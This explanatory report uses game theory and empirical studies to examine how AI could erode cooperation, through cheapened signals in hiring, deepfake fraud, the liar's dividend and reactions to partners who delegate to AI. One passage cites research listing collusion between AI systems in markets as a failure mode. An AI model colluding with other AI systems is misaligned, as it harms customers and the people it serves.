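# How new technologies, including advanced AI, could make cooperation between people and groups harder

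## What cooperation is and what it depends on

Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. They live in different towns and agree to swap by post. Both benefit if they both send their caps, but each would benefit more by receiving the other's cap without sending their own. If both reason that way, neither sends anything. The example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), which uses it to argue that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome this problem or find a way around it.

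*Cooperation* means acting for joint benefit when each party could gain, at least at first, by not doing so. *Defection* means breaking or exploiting a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain. The parties can be people, firms or states, and the arrangement can be a supply contract, a fishing quota or an arms treaty. New technologies can make cooperation harder to sustain by making defection harder to detect or more profitable, or by leaving the parties with less need of each other. Whether advanced AI will do this on a large scale is an open question, and it is hard even to state without a fairly exact idea of what sustains cooperation.

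### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each person's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other cap is worth 3. If both post, each gets 3. If both keep, each gets 1. Someone who posts and receives nothing has 0, and someone who keeps one cap and receives the other has 4. Textbooks commonly put 5 in place of that 4, which gives these payoffs for Rose:

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
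| **Rose cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Rose defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Rose gets more by defecting, whatever Bill does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Bill faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call any game with payoffs in this order (T > R > P > S) a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other.

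The rest of this report mostly uses two differences between these payoffs. The *temptation* is T − R, the extra payoff from defecting while the other side still cooperates. The *value of the relationship* is R − P, how much more a party gets from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In the table, both happen to equal 2.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the write-up, observed that repeated play is a different problem from playing once. When the players don't know which round will be the last, he noted, a strategy of cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever can be stable.

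### Repetition and detection

Suppose Bill and Rose swap something every month. Let δ (delta) be the *weight of the future*, which is how much the next round counts compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round, since the mathematics is the same. If δ is the chance of another round, dealings last ten rounds on average when δ = 0.9 and two and a half when δ = 0.6. Let q be the *detection probability*, the chance per round that the victim notices a defection and identifies who did it. Once that happens, both sides defect in every later round.

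Rose is thinking about cheating once. This month she would get T instead of R, a gain of T − R. With probability 1 − q Bill notices nothing and the swaps carry on as before. With probability q he does notice, and from next month she gets P instead of R, every month. Those future losses of R − P, weighted by δ, then δ², then δ³ and so on, add up to (R − P) · δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay as long as the gain is no bigger than the expected loss:

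T − R ≤ q · (R − P) · δ/(1 − δ)

Divide both sides by R − P and this becomes

**q · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)**

The right-hand side is the temptation relative to the value of the relationship. The left-hand side is the punishment a cheat should expect, which grows with the chance of getting caught and with how much the future matters. The inequality is the same if Rose plans to cheat every month until she is caught, so she can't get around it by being persistent. With perfect detection (q = 1), it reduces to δ ≥ g/(1 + g), where g is the right-hand side of the original inequality. This is the standard condition in the research literature, as set out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016).

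The derivation assumes that Bill learns of cheating only through detection, never from his own losses. This is unrealistic for caps, because an empty letterbox is fairly good evidence of cheating. The assumption is more reasonable where the harm is hidden, slow, or easy to blame on bad luck, as with a counterfeit part that fails after two years or a neighbour who takes more fish than the quota allows. The model also leaves out false alarms. If Bill sometimes accuses Rose when she has been honest, the arrangement eventually breaks down even though nobody cheated.

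Here is how high q has to be in four cases.

| | δ | T | P | Lowest workable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The future counts for less | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cheating gains more | 0.9 | 11 | 1 | 0.44 |
| The parties need each other less | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 0.22 |

At the starting point, Bill only has to catch about one cheat in nine. This low threshold probably partly explains why cooperation is so common among people who expect to keep dealing with each other. Each of the other rows shows one way a technology can make cooperation harder. A fourth way is to lower q itself. If Bill catches 30% of cheats and a new concealment tool cuts that to 10%, the deal in the first row fails even though the payoffs haven't changed.

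(The third row needs a small repair. With T = 11 and S = 0, Bill and Rose would do better by taking turns at cheating each other, for an average of 5.5 a round, than by cooperating for 3. To rule that out S has to fall below −5, so that being cheated hurts more as cheating gains more. S doesn't appear in the condition, so the 0.44 stands.)

The effects of these changes also multiply. If δ fell to 0.6 and P rose to 2 at the same time, q would have to be at least 1.33, which is impossible because q is a probability and can't exceed 1. Good enough monitoring could have preserved Bill and Rose's arrangement after either change alone, but no amount of monitoring could preserve it after both.

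Punishing forever is the harshest response, so these values of q are the lowest possible. If Bill withholds cooperation for only three rounds and then forgives, the starting-point figure rises from 0.11 to 0.41. People do seem to forgive. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette survey, subjects who got unreliable information about their partner became more likely to wait for repeated bad signs before punishing, or to return to cooperation afterwards. This is sensible when a bad sign might be a mistake, but it means real arrangements need more detection than the table shows.

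### Doubt about the other side

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is also stable. If Rose expects Bill to keep his cap, she does best to keep hers.

Laboratory evidence supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people who played prisoner's dilemmas for money. The games were either one-shot or repeated with a random end, and players had full information about each other's moves. By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the opening round when the condition failed, and 49% when it held. So the condition matters, but about half of people defected even when it held.

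One reason is fear of being the only one who cooperates. Suppose Rose thinks Bill is either someone who cooperates until he is cheated or someone who always cheats, and suppose detection is perfect. With the starting payoffs and δ = 0.9, she does better by cooperating if she thinks the chance that he is the first type is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. At δ = 0.6, the threshold is 50%. If δ is 0.9 but S falls from 0 to −6, so that being cheated is ruinous, the threshold rises from 6% to about 30%, although nothing in the condition has changed. A technology that made being cheated more harmful could therefore make cooperation harder without making cheating more profitable.

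Real players respond to that kind of risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette also sorted their data by whether cooperating would be the better choice for someone who thought the other player was as likely to be a cooperator as not. In the opening round of the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated when it was the better choice, compared with 16% when it wasn't. People can remove some of the doubt by showing convincingly which type they are. One way to do this is with a *costly signal*, an act that isn't worth copying for people who lack the quality it signals.

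Experience also matters a great deal. In the first game, 51% cooperated where the condition held and 34% where it didn't, a much smaller gap than later. The gap grew as people learned, mostly because they stopped cooperating where cooperation couldn't last. People who have just encountered a new technology may be more like players in their first game than in their seventh. If so, their early behaviour is a weak guide to what they will eventually do.

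### Trust and checking

People can cooperate without trusting each other. *Trust* here means a belief that another party will cooperate, strong enough to act on without full checking. An employer who watches everything an employee does can give that employee great responsibility without trusting them. Cook, Hardin and Levi give this example in *Cooperation Without Trust?* and argue that courts, monitoring and concern for reputation produce much of the cooperation that people usually credit to trust. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* calls the alternative to trust *assurance*, which is the expectation that a partner will cooperate because the partner's incentives favor it.

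Philosophers tend to prefer a fuller definition of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people involves accepting some vulnerability to them, and past a certain point, the more one monitors them the less one trusts them. Many philosophers add that the trusted person must have the right sort of motive, such as goodwill, because a friend who breaks a promise betrays us, whereas a broken alarm clock only disappoints us. The thinner definition misses that difference, but it has the practical advantage that an observer can see whether somebody checks and can't see goodwill.

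*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models the thinner idea. Its simulated agents play repeated games in which checking whether a partner cooperated has a cost. Tit for tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, bears that cost every round. A trusting version checks every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, then checks only a quarter of the time. Agents copy whichever strategies earn more. Tit for tat did well when checking was free, but became much rarer when checking cost a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation. At that cost, adding the trusting strategy raised the overall level of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the model also included a strategy designed to exploit it by cooperating until the partner stops watching closely and then cheating.

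Trust therefore saves money on checking, and that saving can make cooperation worthwhile. But less checking also limits q, the chance of catching a cheat. Someone who checks one round in four catches at most a quarter of cheats. With the starting payoffs and δ = 0.9, that is enough, because cooperation needs a q of only 0.11. If T then rises to 11, it is too little, and a person who keeps checking at the old rate can be exploited without having noticed any change in their partner. In runs where agents also made occasional mistakes, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when Perret and colleagues cut checking to 4% of rounds.

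People can cooperate without trusting each other, so a survey that shows falling trust is not by itself evidence of falling cooperation. Cook and colleagues argue that distrust often helps, since it pushes people to build institutions that limit the damage a cheat can do. But courts and inspectors only help people who believe them, and *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later volume from the same research programme, warns that deep and widespread distrust of government can undermine the institutions that let strangers deal with each other safely.

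### Commitment and the division of the gains

A *commitment* is a promise backed by something that prevents the party making it from breaking it later, or leaves them worse off if they do. Without one, two parties can run into a *commitment problem*, where a bargain they both want fails because one of them would later have reason to break it.

Medieval trade provides a much-debated example. Eleventh-century Maghribi merchants, Jewish traders in the Mediterranean, profited from sending goods to overseas agents, who could easily have stolen them. A merchant who expected theft wouldn't hire an agent, and both would lose out. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the merchants solved this with a coalition that shared information about agents' conduct, so that an agent's reputation was at stake in every deal. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract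 Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They find no case in the evidence that shows such a coalition existed, and they point out that the traders also used the courts. On both accounts an agent had something to lose by cheating, but the historians disagree about who could impose that loss.

Arrangements like these go beyond the two-person model, since the person who punishes may not be the person who was cheated. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of whole populations and stresses three things that determine how far cooperation can extend: who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A big society can keep q high for a trader who meets each customer only once, provided that news of the trader's conduct spreads.

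The condition also leaves out any argument over who gets what. So far, a deal has given Bill and Rose 3 each. Suppose instead that they can divide the total of 6 however they like, perhaps by adding cash to one of the parcels. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no bargain, here 1 each. That leaves gains of 4 to share, and any split of the 6 that gives each of them more than 1 is better for both than no deal. *Bargaining power* is the ability to obtain a larger share of those gains. It often comes from a good disagreement point, because a party that would do well without a deal can insist on more.

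Suppose Bill holds out for 4.5 and Rose accepts 1.5, which she still prefers to no deal. If cheating would still bring her 5, her temptation is now 3.5 and the relationship is worth only 0.5 to her. With δ = 0.9, Bill then has to catch at least 78% of her defections, compared with 11% under an equal split. A technology that strengthens one side's bargaining position can therefore weaken an agreement that still benefits both. It can also prevent them from reaching one, if each overestimates what the other will concede.

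The argument so far assumes that payoffs stay the same from one round to the next. If power is shifting, the side that expects to become stronger may be unable to credibly promise that it won't demand new terms later, and the side that expects to become weaker may prefer to act while it still can. This is an especially dangerous form of the commitment problem, and it can arise even between states that detect every violation and care a great deal about the future.

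### What counts as harder

A technology makes cooperation *harder* if it leaves fewer mutually beneficial arrangements that the parties can reach or keep. Deals that never start are usually harder to detect than broken deals, which leave evidence such as lawsuits and angry letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players can also stay out, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In that game, a person who expects to be cheated declines to play. An observer who counted only betrayals would see none, and might conclude that all was well when people were too afraid to trade.

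The definition describes arrangements and does not directly measure welfare. In the last row of the table, P rises from 1 to 2 because each side has become better able to manage alone. Cooperation is harder because it needs twice the detection, but if it collapses, each party falls back to 2 instead of 1. Harder cooperation is still a loss compared with the 3 they could have had, but not always compared with the world before the technology arrived.

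Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Firms in a cartel fit the definition of cooperation because all of them gain from high prices, though each could gain more by quietly undercutting the rest. When none of them does, their customers pay more. A technology that made price-fixing impossible to sustain would make cooperation harder for the firms and leave their customers better off. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems unable to make credible commitments may miss out on mutual gains, but they also list collusion between AI systems, for example in markets, as a separate failure.

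## Signals of honesty that AI makes cheap to imitate

Rose is about to swap caps with a stranger and wants to know whether he posts caps or keeps them. Asking him won't help, because a cheat would also say he posts them. She gets evidence of his honesty only if he does something that most cheats don't find worth doing.

Michael Spence used education to explain how a costly signal works in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful, but able people need less effort to complete it. The degree can then be demanding enough that the higher wage is worth the effort only for able people. Employers who pay graduates more will find that graduates are more able, as they expected.

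A signal of honesty works when the gain from being believed is more than the signal costs an honest sender but less than it would cost a dishonest one. For example, a carefully tailored proposal might win a freelancer a contract worth $100. If writing it costs a good worker $20 in time and a bad one $130, because the bad one would first have to find out what the job involves, only good workers will write one. If it costs both the same, the employer learns nothing, because at $20 both would write one and at $130 neither would. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for both, both will write one, and the employer can no longer use the proposal to tell them apart.

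Real signals are less reliable than this, because some dishonest people send them and some honest people don't. Suppose Rose gains 2 from a deal with an honest stranger and loses 3 from a deal with a dishonest one. A deal is worth entering if she thinks the stranger is at least 60% likely to be honest. Half of strangers are honest, so without more information she refuses. Suppose also that 90% of honest strangers and 20% of dishonest ones send her a long, knowledgeable letter about caps. Out of 1,000 strangers, 450 honest and 100 dishonest ones write. A stranger who writes is therefore honest with probability 450/550, or about 82%, so Rose accepts.

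Then AI starts writing letters, and 85% of dishonest strangers send one. Now 450 honest and 425 dishonest strangers send letters, so the probability that a sender is honest falls to 0.51, and Rose refuses them all. The honest senders lose deals that would have benefited both sides, even though the strangers are as honest as before. This loss can come suddenly, because Rose would have kept accepting until 60% of dishonest strangers were sending letters. The letters could have become much less reliable before she changed her decision.

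If 70% of strangers were honest, Rose would deal with them even without a signal. Her total gain from 1,000 strangers would still fall from 1,080 to 500 after the arrival of AI, because she would now be dealing with all the cheats as well. The number of deals would rise, so anyone who only counted deals would miss this loss.

### Job applications

The best evidence comes from hiring. Employers have the same problem as Rose, though the qualities they can't see are mostly ability and reliability, which aren't quite the same as honesty.

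Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to grade how closely each proposal engaged with the particular job, and click times to measure how long the worker spent on it.

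Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job by as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could learn something from this effort even though workers spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the job post and replying.

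By spring 2024, the website had added a button that wrote proposals, and the same improvement in tailoring was worth only $14.85. Among proposals written with the button, those that took workers longest tended to be the least tailored. Across the whole market, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job well, even though tailoring scores varied more than before.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the pre-ChatGPT data, then removed the proposals to estimate the effect of losing the signal completely. In this simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, while the share of jobs that get filled falls by only 1.5%. Abler workers are hired less often partly because those on the site tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers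 choose on price.

The real market looks healthier than the simulated one. After ChatGPT's release, the job completion rate was 99% of its earlier level, and it would probably have fallen further if employers were hiring many more bad workers. But proposals still had some value at that point, and AI may also have hidden some of the damage by helping weak coders finish jobs they would once have abandoned.

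*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the April 2023 launch of the proposal-writing button more closely, using 5.8 million applications from that year. Only workers on certain paid plans had the button, so workers without it could serve as a comparison group. Using the button raised the overlap in wording between letter and job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer starting a private chat with the applicant) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

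The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group may have been written with other AI tools. Still, employers couldn't reliably tell which letters had taken effort, so workers who kept writing every letter by hand probably got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while those who hadn't cut it by about a quarter.

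*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, found a less dramatic effect in an experiment on entry-level jobs. The 137 participants, all job-seeking students at two Dutch universities, each wrote a cover letter to one of four large companies. Only one group could use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know about the two groups, rated that group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the biggest gains among weaker applicants. But they were no keener to interview applicants from that group. ChatGPT had mostly improved generic parts such as introductions and conclusions, while recruiters cared about motivation and clarity.

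That is mildly reassuring, but the students were using ChatGPT 3.5 in spring 2024. It did little to improve their accounts of why they wanted the job, and models in late 2026 probably do better. Even then, 401 recruiters in a follow-up experiment did no better than chance at identifying which letters applicants had written with AI.

Making writing easier can also help employers. Abbas Nejad and colleagues compare their results with a 2021 experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who gave jobseekers software that suggested corrections to their writing. Jobseekers who got the software were more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied. Corrected writing can make a person's abilities easier to see. Galdin and Silbert argue that AI helps when writers want to inform and does damage when they want to persuade. A worker competing with sixty others for the same job has much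 more reason to exaggerate than one explaining which kind of job they would enjoy.

### Rationing what effort used to limit

Effort limits how much people send as well as who sends it, and some institutions relied on this without planning to, including arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

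A paper may take less work than it used to, but under a cap of two per author, each submission uses up a place, so authors have a reason to send their best two. The American Economic Association deliberately applied the same idea in 2006, when it began letting new economists on the job market send a note of special interest to just two employers. The notes take almost no effort to write, but an employer who receives one knows that the applicant passed over nearly every other employer.

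The arXiv cap is easier to get around. It applies only to whoever submits the paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. It also doesn't affect the many people who submit one or two papers a month. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

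Avasthi (2026) objects that human moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, and that even rejected papers count towards the submission limit. The complaint has some force, because a researcher with three papers has to hold one back whether they are good or bad. Rationing protects the moderators' time but does very little to help them identify which papers deserve it.

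### Forged voices, faces and documents

A familiar voice on the telephone works much like a costly signal. Your sister can produce her own voice without effort, but until recently almost nobody else could imitate it. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

Faces have also become easy to imitate. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company had paid about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) to fraudsters. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The employee had been suspicious of a message asking for a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The call served as a check on the message, but the colleagues were all fakes, and seeing them persuaded the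 employee to pay.

Identity documents have a similar weakness when people see only pictures of them. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a service that sold realistic images of fake identity documents for $15 and claimed to make them with neural networks. 404 Media used one of the images to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check.

Companies can respond by calling back on a known number or requiring a second signature. These precautions are sensible, but they also slow down every genuine request. A finance director who needs an urgent payment can no longer get one just by asking on a video call.

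### The liar's dividend

Forgery can also help someone who has really been recorded cheating. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron argue in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that as the public learns how easy it is to fake a video, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss a real one. They call this benefit the *liar's dividend*. It grows when campaigns to warn people about fakes succeed.

Suppose Rose thinks there is a 20% chance that Bill has cheated her, and then she sees a video of him doing it. If such videos turn up for 60% of cheaters and 1% of honest people, she should be 94% sure he cheated. If forgery raises the rate among honest people to 30%, she should be only 33% sure. Her confidence depends on how common she believes forgeries are, so Bill's denial can work even if they are rare.

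Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. That figure is an average over all sorts of content, so it is little help in judging footage from a known camera or a named witness. Someone who applied it to every video would doubt a lot of good evidence.

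In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling true reports of scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a made-up response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, but the same claim had little or no effect when the evidence was a video. The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

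So the liar's dividend exists, but it didn't extend to video, the evidence that deepfakes threaten most directly. This may change, because Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, when people could still usually trust what they saw. They also studied voters judging politicians. A business partner who stands to lose money might be harder to persuade, or might stop dealing with anyone whose conduct is in doubt.

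Hostile states each have a motive to forge evidence and to reject the other's. In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. CBS News reports that Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, while President Trump initially suggested that it could have been somebody else's. He was questioning who owned the missile, not whether the footage was real. Deepfakes add another to the many ways states can already deny evidence.

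### Other signals, and who pays for them

People can respond by switching to signals that AI can't imitate, and to some extent they already have. On Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert found that a reputation one standard deviation higher was worth as much to a worker as cutting their price by $27.96 before ChatGPT, and by $46.24 afterwards. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22% after the launch of the button. They detected no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over the following five months. This is good evidence that a market can keep functioning after losing one signal, at least where employers can easily look up a worker's past ratings.

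Employers can also test people directly. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations, live tests, and contracts for the first tenth of a job. AI may make some of this cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which 70,000 applicants had an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. But a conversation over video is only a safe test if the person on the screen is real. In June 2022, the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs. Meeting in person avoids that problem, but travel costs more for applicants who live farther away.

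For pictures and recordings, the main substitute is proof of origin, or *provenance*. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other organisations began developing in 2021, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Forging the signature without the key is practically impossible, so the signal is again much harder for dishonest senders to produce than for honest ones. But a signed photo can still mislead, because a certified camera can photograph a fake image on a screen. Genuine files can also lack a record, since many websites remove it when somebody uploads a file and old phones never create one.

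Other schemes try to prove that an account belongs to a person. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a trusted issuer give each person at most one digital credential, which the holder could use to show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. A company called World already offers something similar to people who let it scan their irises. This *proof of personhood* doesn't show that the holder is honest, because dishonest people can also get credentials, or buy or borrow them. But it can make it much harder for one person to open a thousand accounts, or to come back under a new name after cheating.

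*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when anyone can drop a name with a bad reputation and start again under a new one, people have reason to distrust every new name. Honest newcomers then have to accept worse treatment until they have built up a record. A credential that stopped cheats from starting again would give people less reason to distrust someone without a record.

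Without something like that, newcomers bear much of the harm from the switch away from written signals. Among the workers who applied for jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data, 71% had never won one on the site before ChatGPT, and 84% hadn't afterwards. A good newcomer used to be able to show their ability by writing a good proposal. The rest of the application is a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation and country, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

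When letters leave Rose only 51% sure that a stranger is honest, she expects to lose 0.43 on each deal. An honest stranger could get her to deal again by offering a discount of that size, in effect paying for the dishonest strangers who write the same letter. A seller with a long record wouldn't need to offer one. Some honest newcomers won't be able to afford the discount and will leave, so a larger share of those who remain will be dishonest and the next discount will have to be bigger.

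A trial can be a better solution. Suppose Rose lets each stranger do a tenth of the deal first, and cheats reveal themselves at that stage. She then risks 0.3 instead of 3 and expects to gain about 0.88 per stranger, so honest newcomers get a chance. But a patient cheat will behave well during the trial and then steal the rest. If all cheats do that, she expects to lose about 0.19 per stranger and is better off refusing strangers again.

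It is less clear that employers everywhere are moving towards workers with a record. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studied contracts on Upwork, another large freelancing site, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the work most exposed to AI, workers' profiles became less important in predicting demand and their prices more so. Cui and colleagues found no significant change in how employers on Freelancer.com responded to price. The Upwork result may have little to do with signals, since AI could have made a worker's own skill matter less for the job. If price does become the main factor, newcomers who can afford to work for less may benefit, while good workers with higher costs will lose out, whether or not they have a record.

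Switching signals is also unusually easy on freelancing sites, because they publish a rating for almost everyone who has worked there. Cui and colleagues note that first-time jobseekers and college applicants may have much less other evidence to offer. One remaining option is a deposit that the sender loses by cheating. It costs an honest person little and a cheat a lot, and AI doesn't change that. But the newcomer has to have the money, and both sides have to trust whoever holds it.

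## How people treat each other when AI acts or advises for them

Suppose Bill knows Rose well enough to swap caps with her, but this month she has let an AI model decide whether to post hers. Bill may treat her worse because he is dealing with a machine. Rose may cheat more readily because she doesn't have to do it herself. If they fall out, each may ask a chatbot who was right and get the answer they wanted. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

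### Reacting to a partner's AI

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied how people behave when ChatGPT makes a partner's decisions. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 2,905 people played five two-player games for money, and in some cases a January 2023 version of ChatGPT decided for one of the players. That player still received the money, so anyone who took advantage of ChatGPT also took advantage of that player.

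In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 57% of people cooperated when their partner decided for themselves and 49% when ChatGPT decided for the partner. In a game where people could entrust money to the partner, 73% did so when the partner decided and 62% when ChatGPT did. People also offered less when splitting a sum if ChatGPT decided for the partner. Dvorak and colleagues estimate that these reactions cut average earnings across all five games by 6%.

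Fear probably explains some of this. Participants rated AI as less trustworthy than people. ChatGPT in fact cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma, but participants got no feedback between games, so they never found that out. Fear can't explain everything, though, because in the trust game, players who had received money chose how much to send back, and nothing their partner did afterwards could hurt them. They returned 2.55 out of a possible 6 when a person had sent the money and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. They seem to have felt that they owed less when the money came from ChatGPT, even though a person would get what they returned.

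*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested how people bargain with others who are labelled as AI. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. Each player saw a label, Human or AI, beside each opponent, but every player was a person and none knew their own label. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms. Exclusion from deals contributed less, since players labelled AI were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human.

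Some groups read that the AI players were independent, and others read that the AI players might be acting for a person. The gap was about 16 pence a round in the first case and 15 pence in the second. The results can't rule out a modest difference, but they give little reason to think that people treat an AI more leniently when it is acting for a person.

Worse terms also make an agreement less stable, as they did when Bill held out for a larger share. If being represented by an AI reduced Rose's usual payoff of 3 by 18%, and the other starting payoffs and δ = 0.9 stayed the same, Bill would have to catch 19% of her defections instead of 11% to keep her cooperating.

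Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found almost no reaction to the same kind of label. Their 236 participants played a *public goods game* in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player got 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among the four. Each token in the pot brought the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the person who gave it. Some groups saw the bot labelled as a human and others as AI. Average contributions differed by less than half a token, and the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five.

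The players in this game saw only the group's total, and they couldn't give less to the AI without also giving less to two people. In the bargaining game, every offer specified what each player would get. The two results are consistent if people treat an AI worse mainly when they can single it out.

However, the public goods game is a weak test of that idea. Some bots gave everything in every round and others gave nothing, yet this made no clear difference to what people contributed. Players who didn't noticeably react to how much the fourth member gave were unlikely to react to whether it was a bot.

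### The price of disclosure

In another version of their experiment, Dvorak and colleagues didn't tell players whether ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. In that version, 57% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and 72% entrusted money, nearly the same rates as when players knew the partner was human. Players expected others to delegate often, and they did delegate 42% of the decisions they could. If they had reduced their trust in proportion, only about 68% would have entrusted money, so they apparently gave unknown partners the benefit of the doubt.

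This creates a conflict between disclosure and cooperation. If people had to disclose their use of AI, their partners would get information they want and would act on, but acting on it would leave both sides worse off. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an earlier example, a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost this advantage when the partners learned that they were bots.

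It is hard to tell how large the conflict is outside the laboratory. When Dvorak and colleagues disclosed the use of AI, they asked each participant for two answers, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged people to treat the two differently. The games also ended before anyone could discover that a partner had secretly delegated to AI. A business partner who learns after a year that a chatbot has been making the decisions might react much worse than one who knew from the start.

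People who admit that they used AI may also be punished for it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people earn a £1 bonus by counting emojis in five pictures. Some of them could look up correct answers from Google's Gemini. Another 491 people in the UK then got 40 pence each, and could spend some of it to destroy the first group's bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of a bonus, and the spender gained nothing. On average, the second group destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the AI for all five pictures, compared with 10% for someone who could have used it but didn't.

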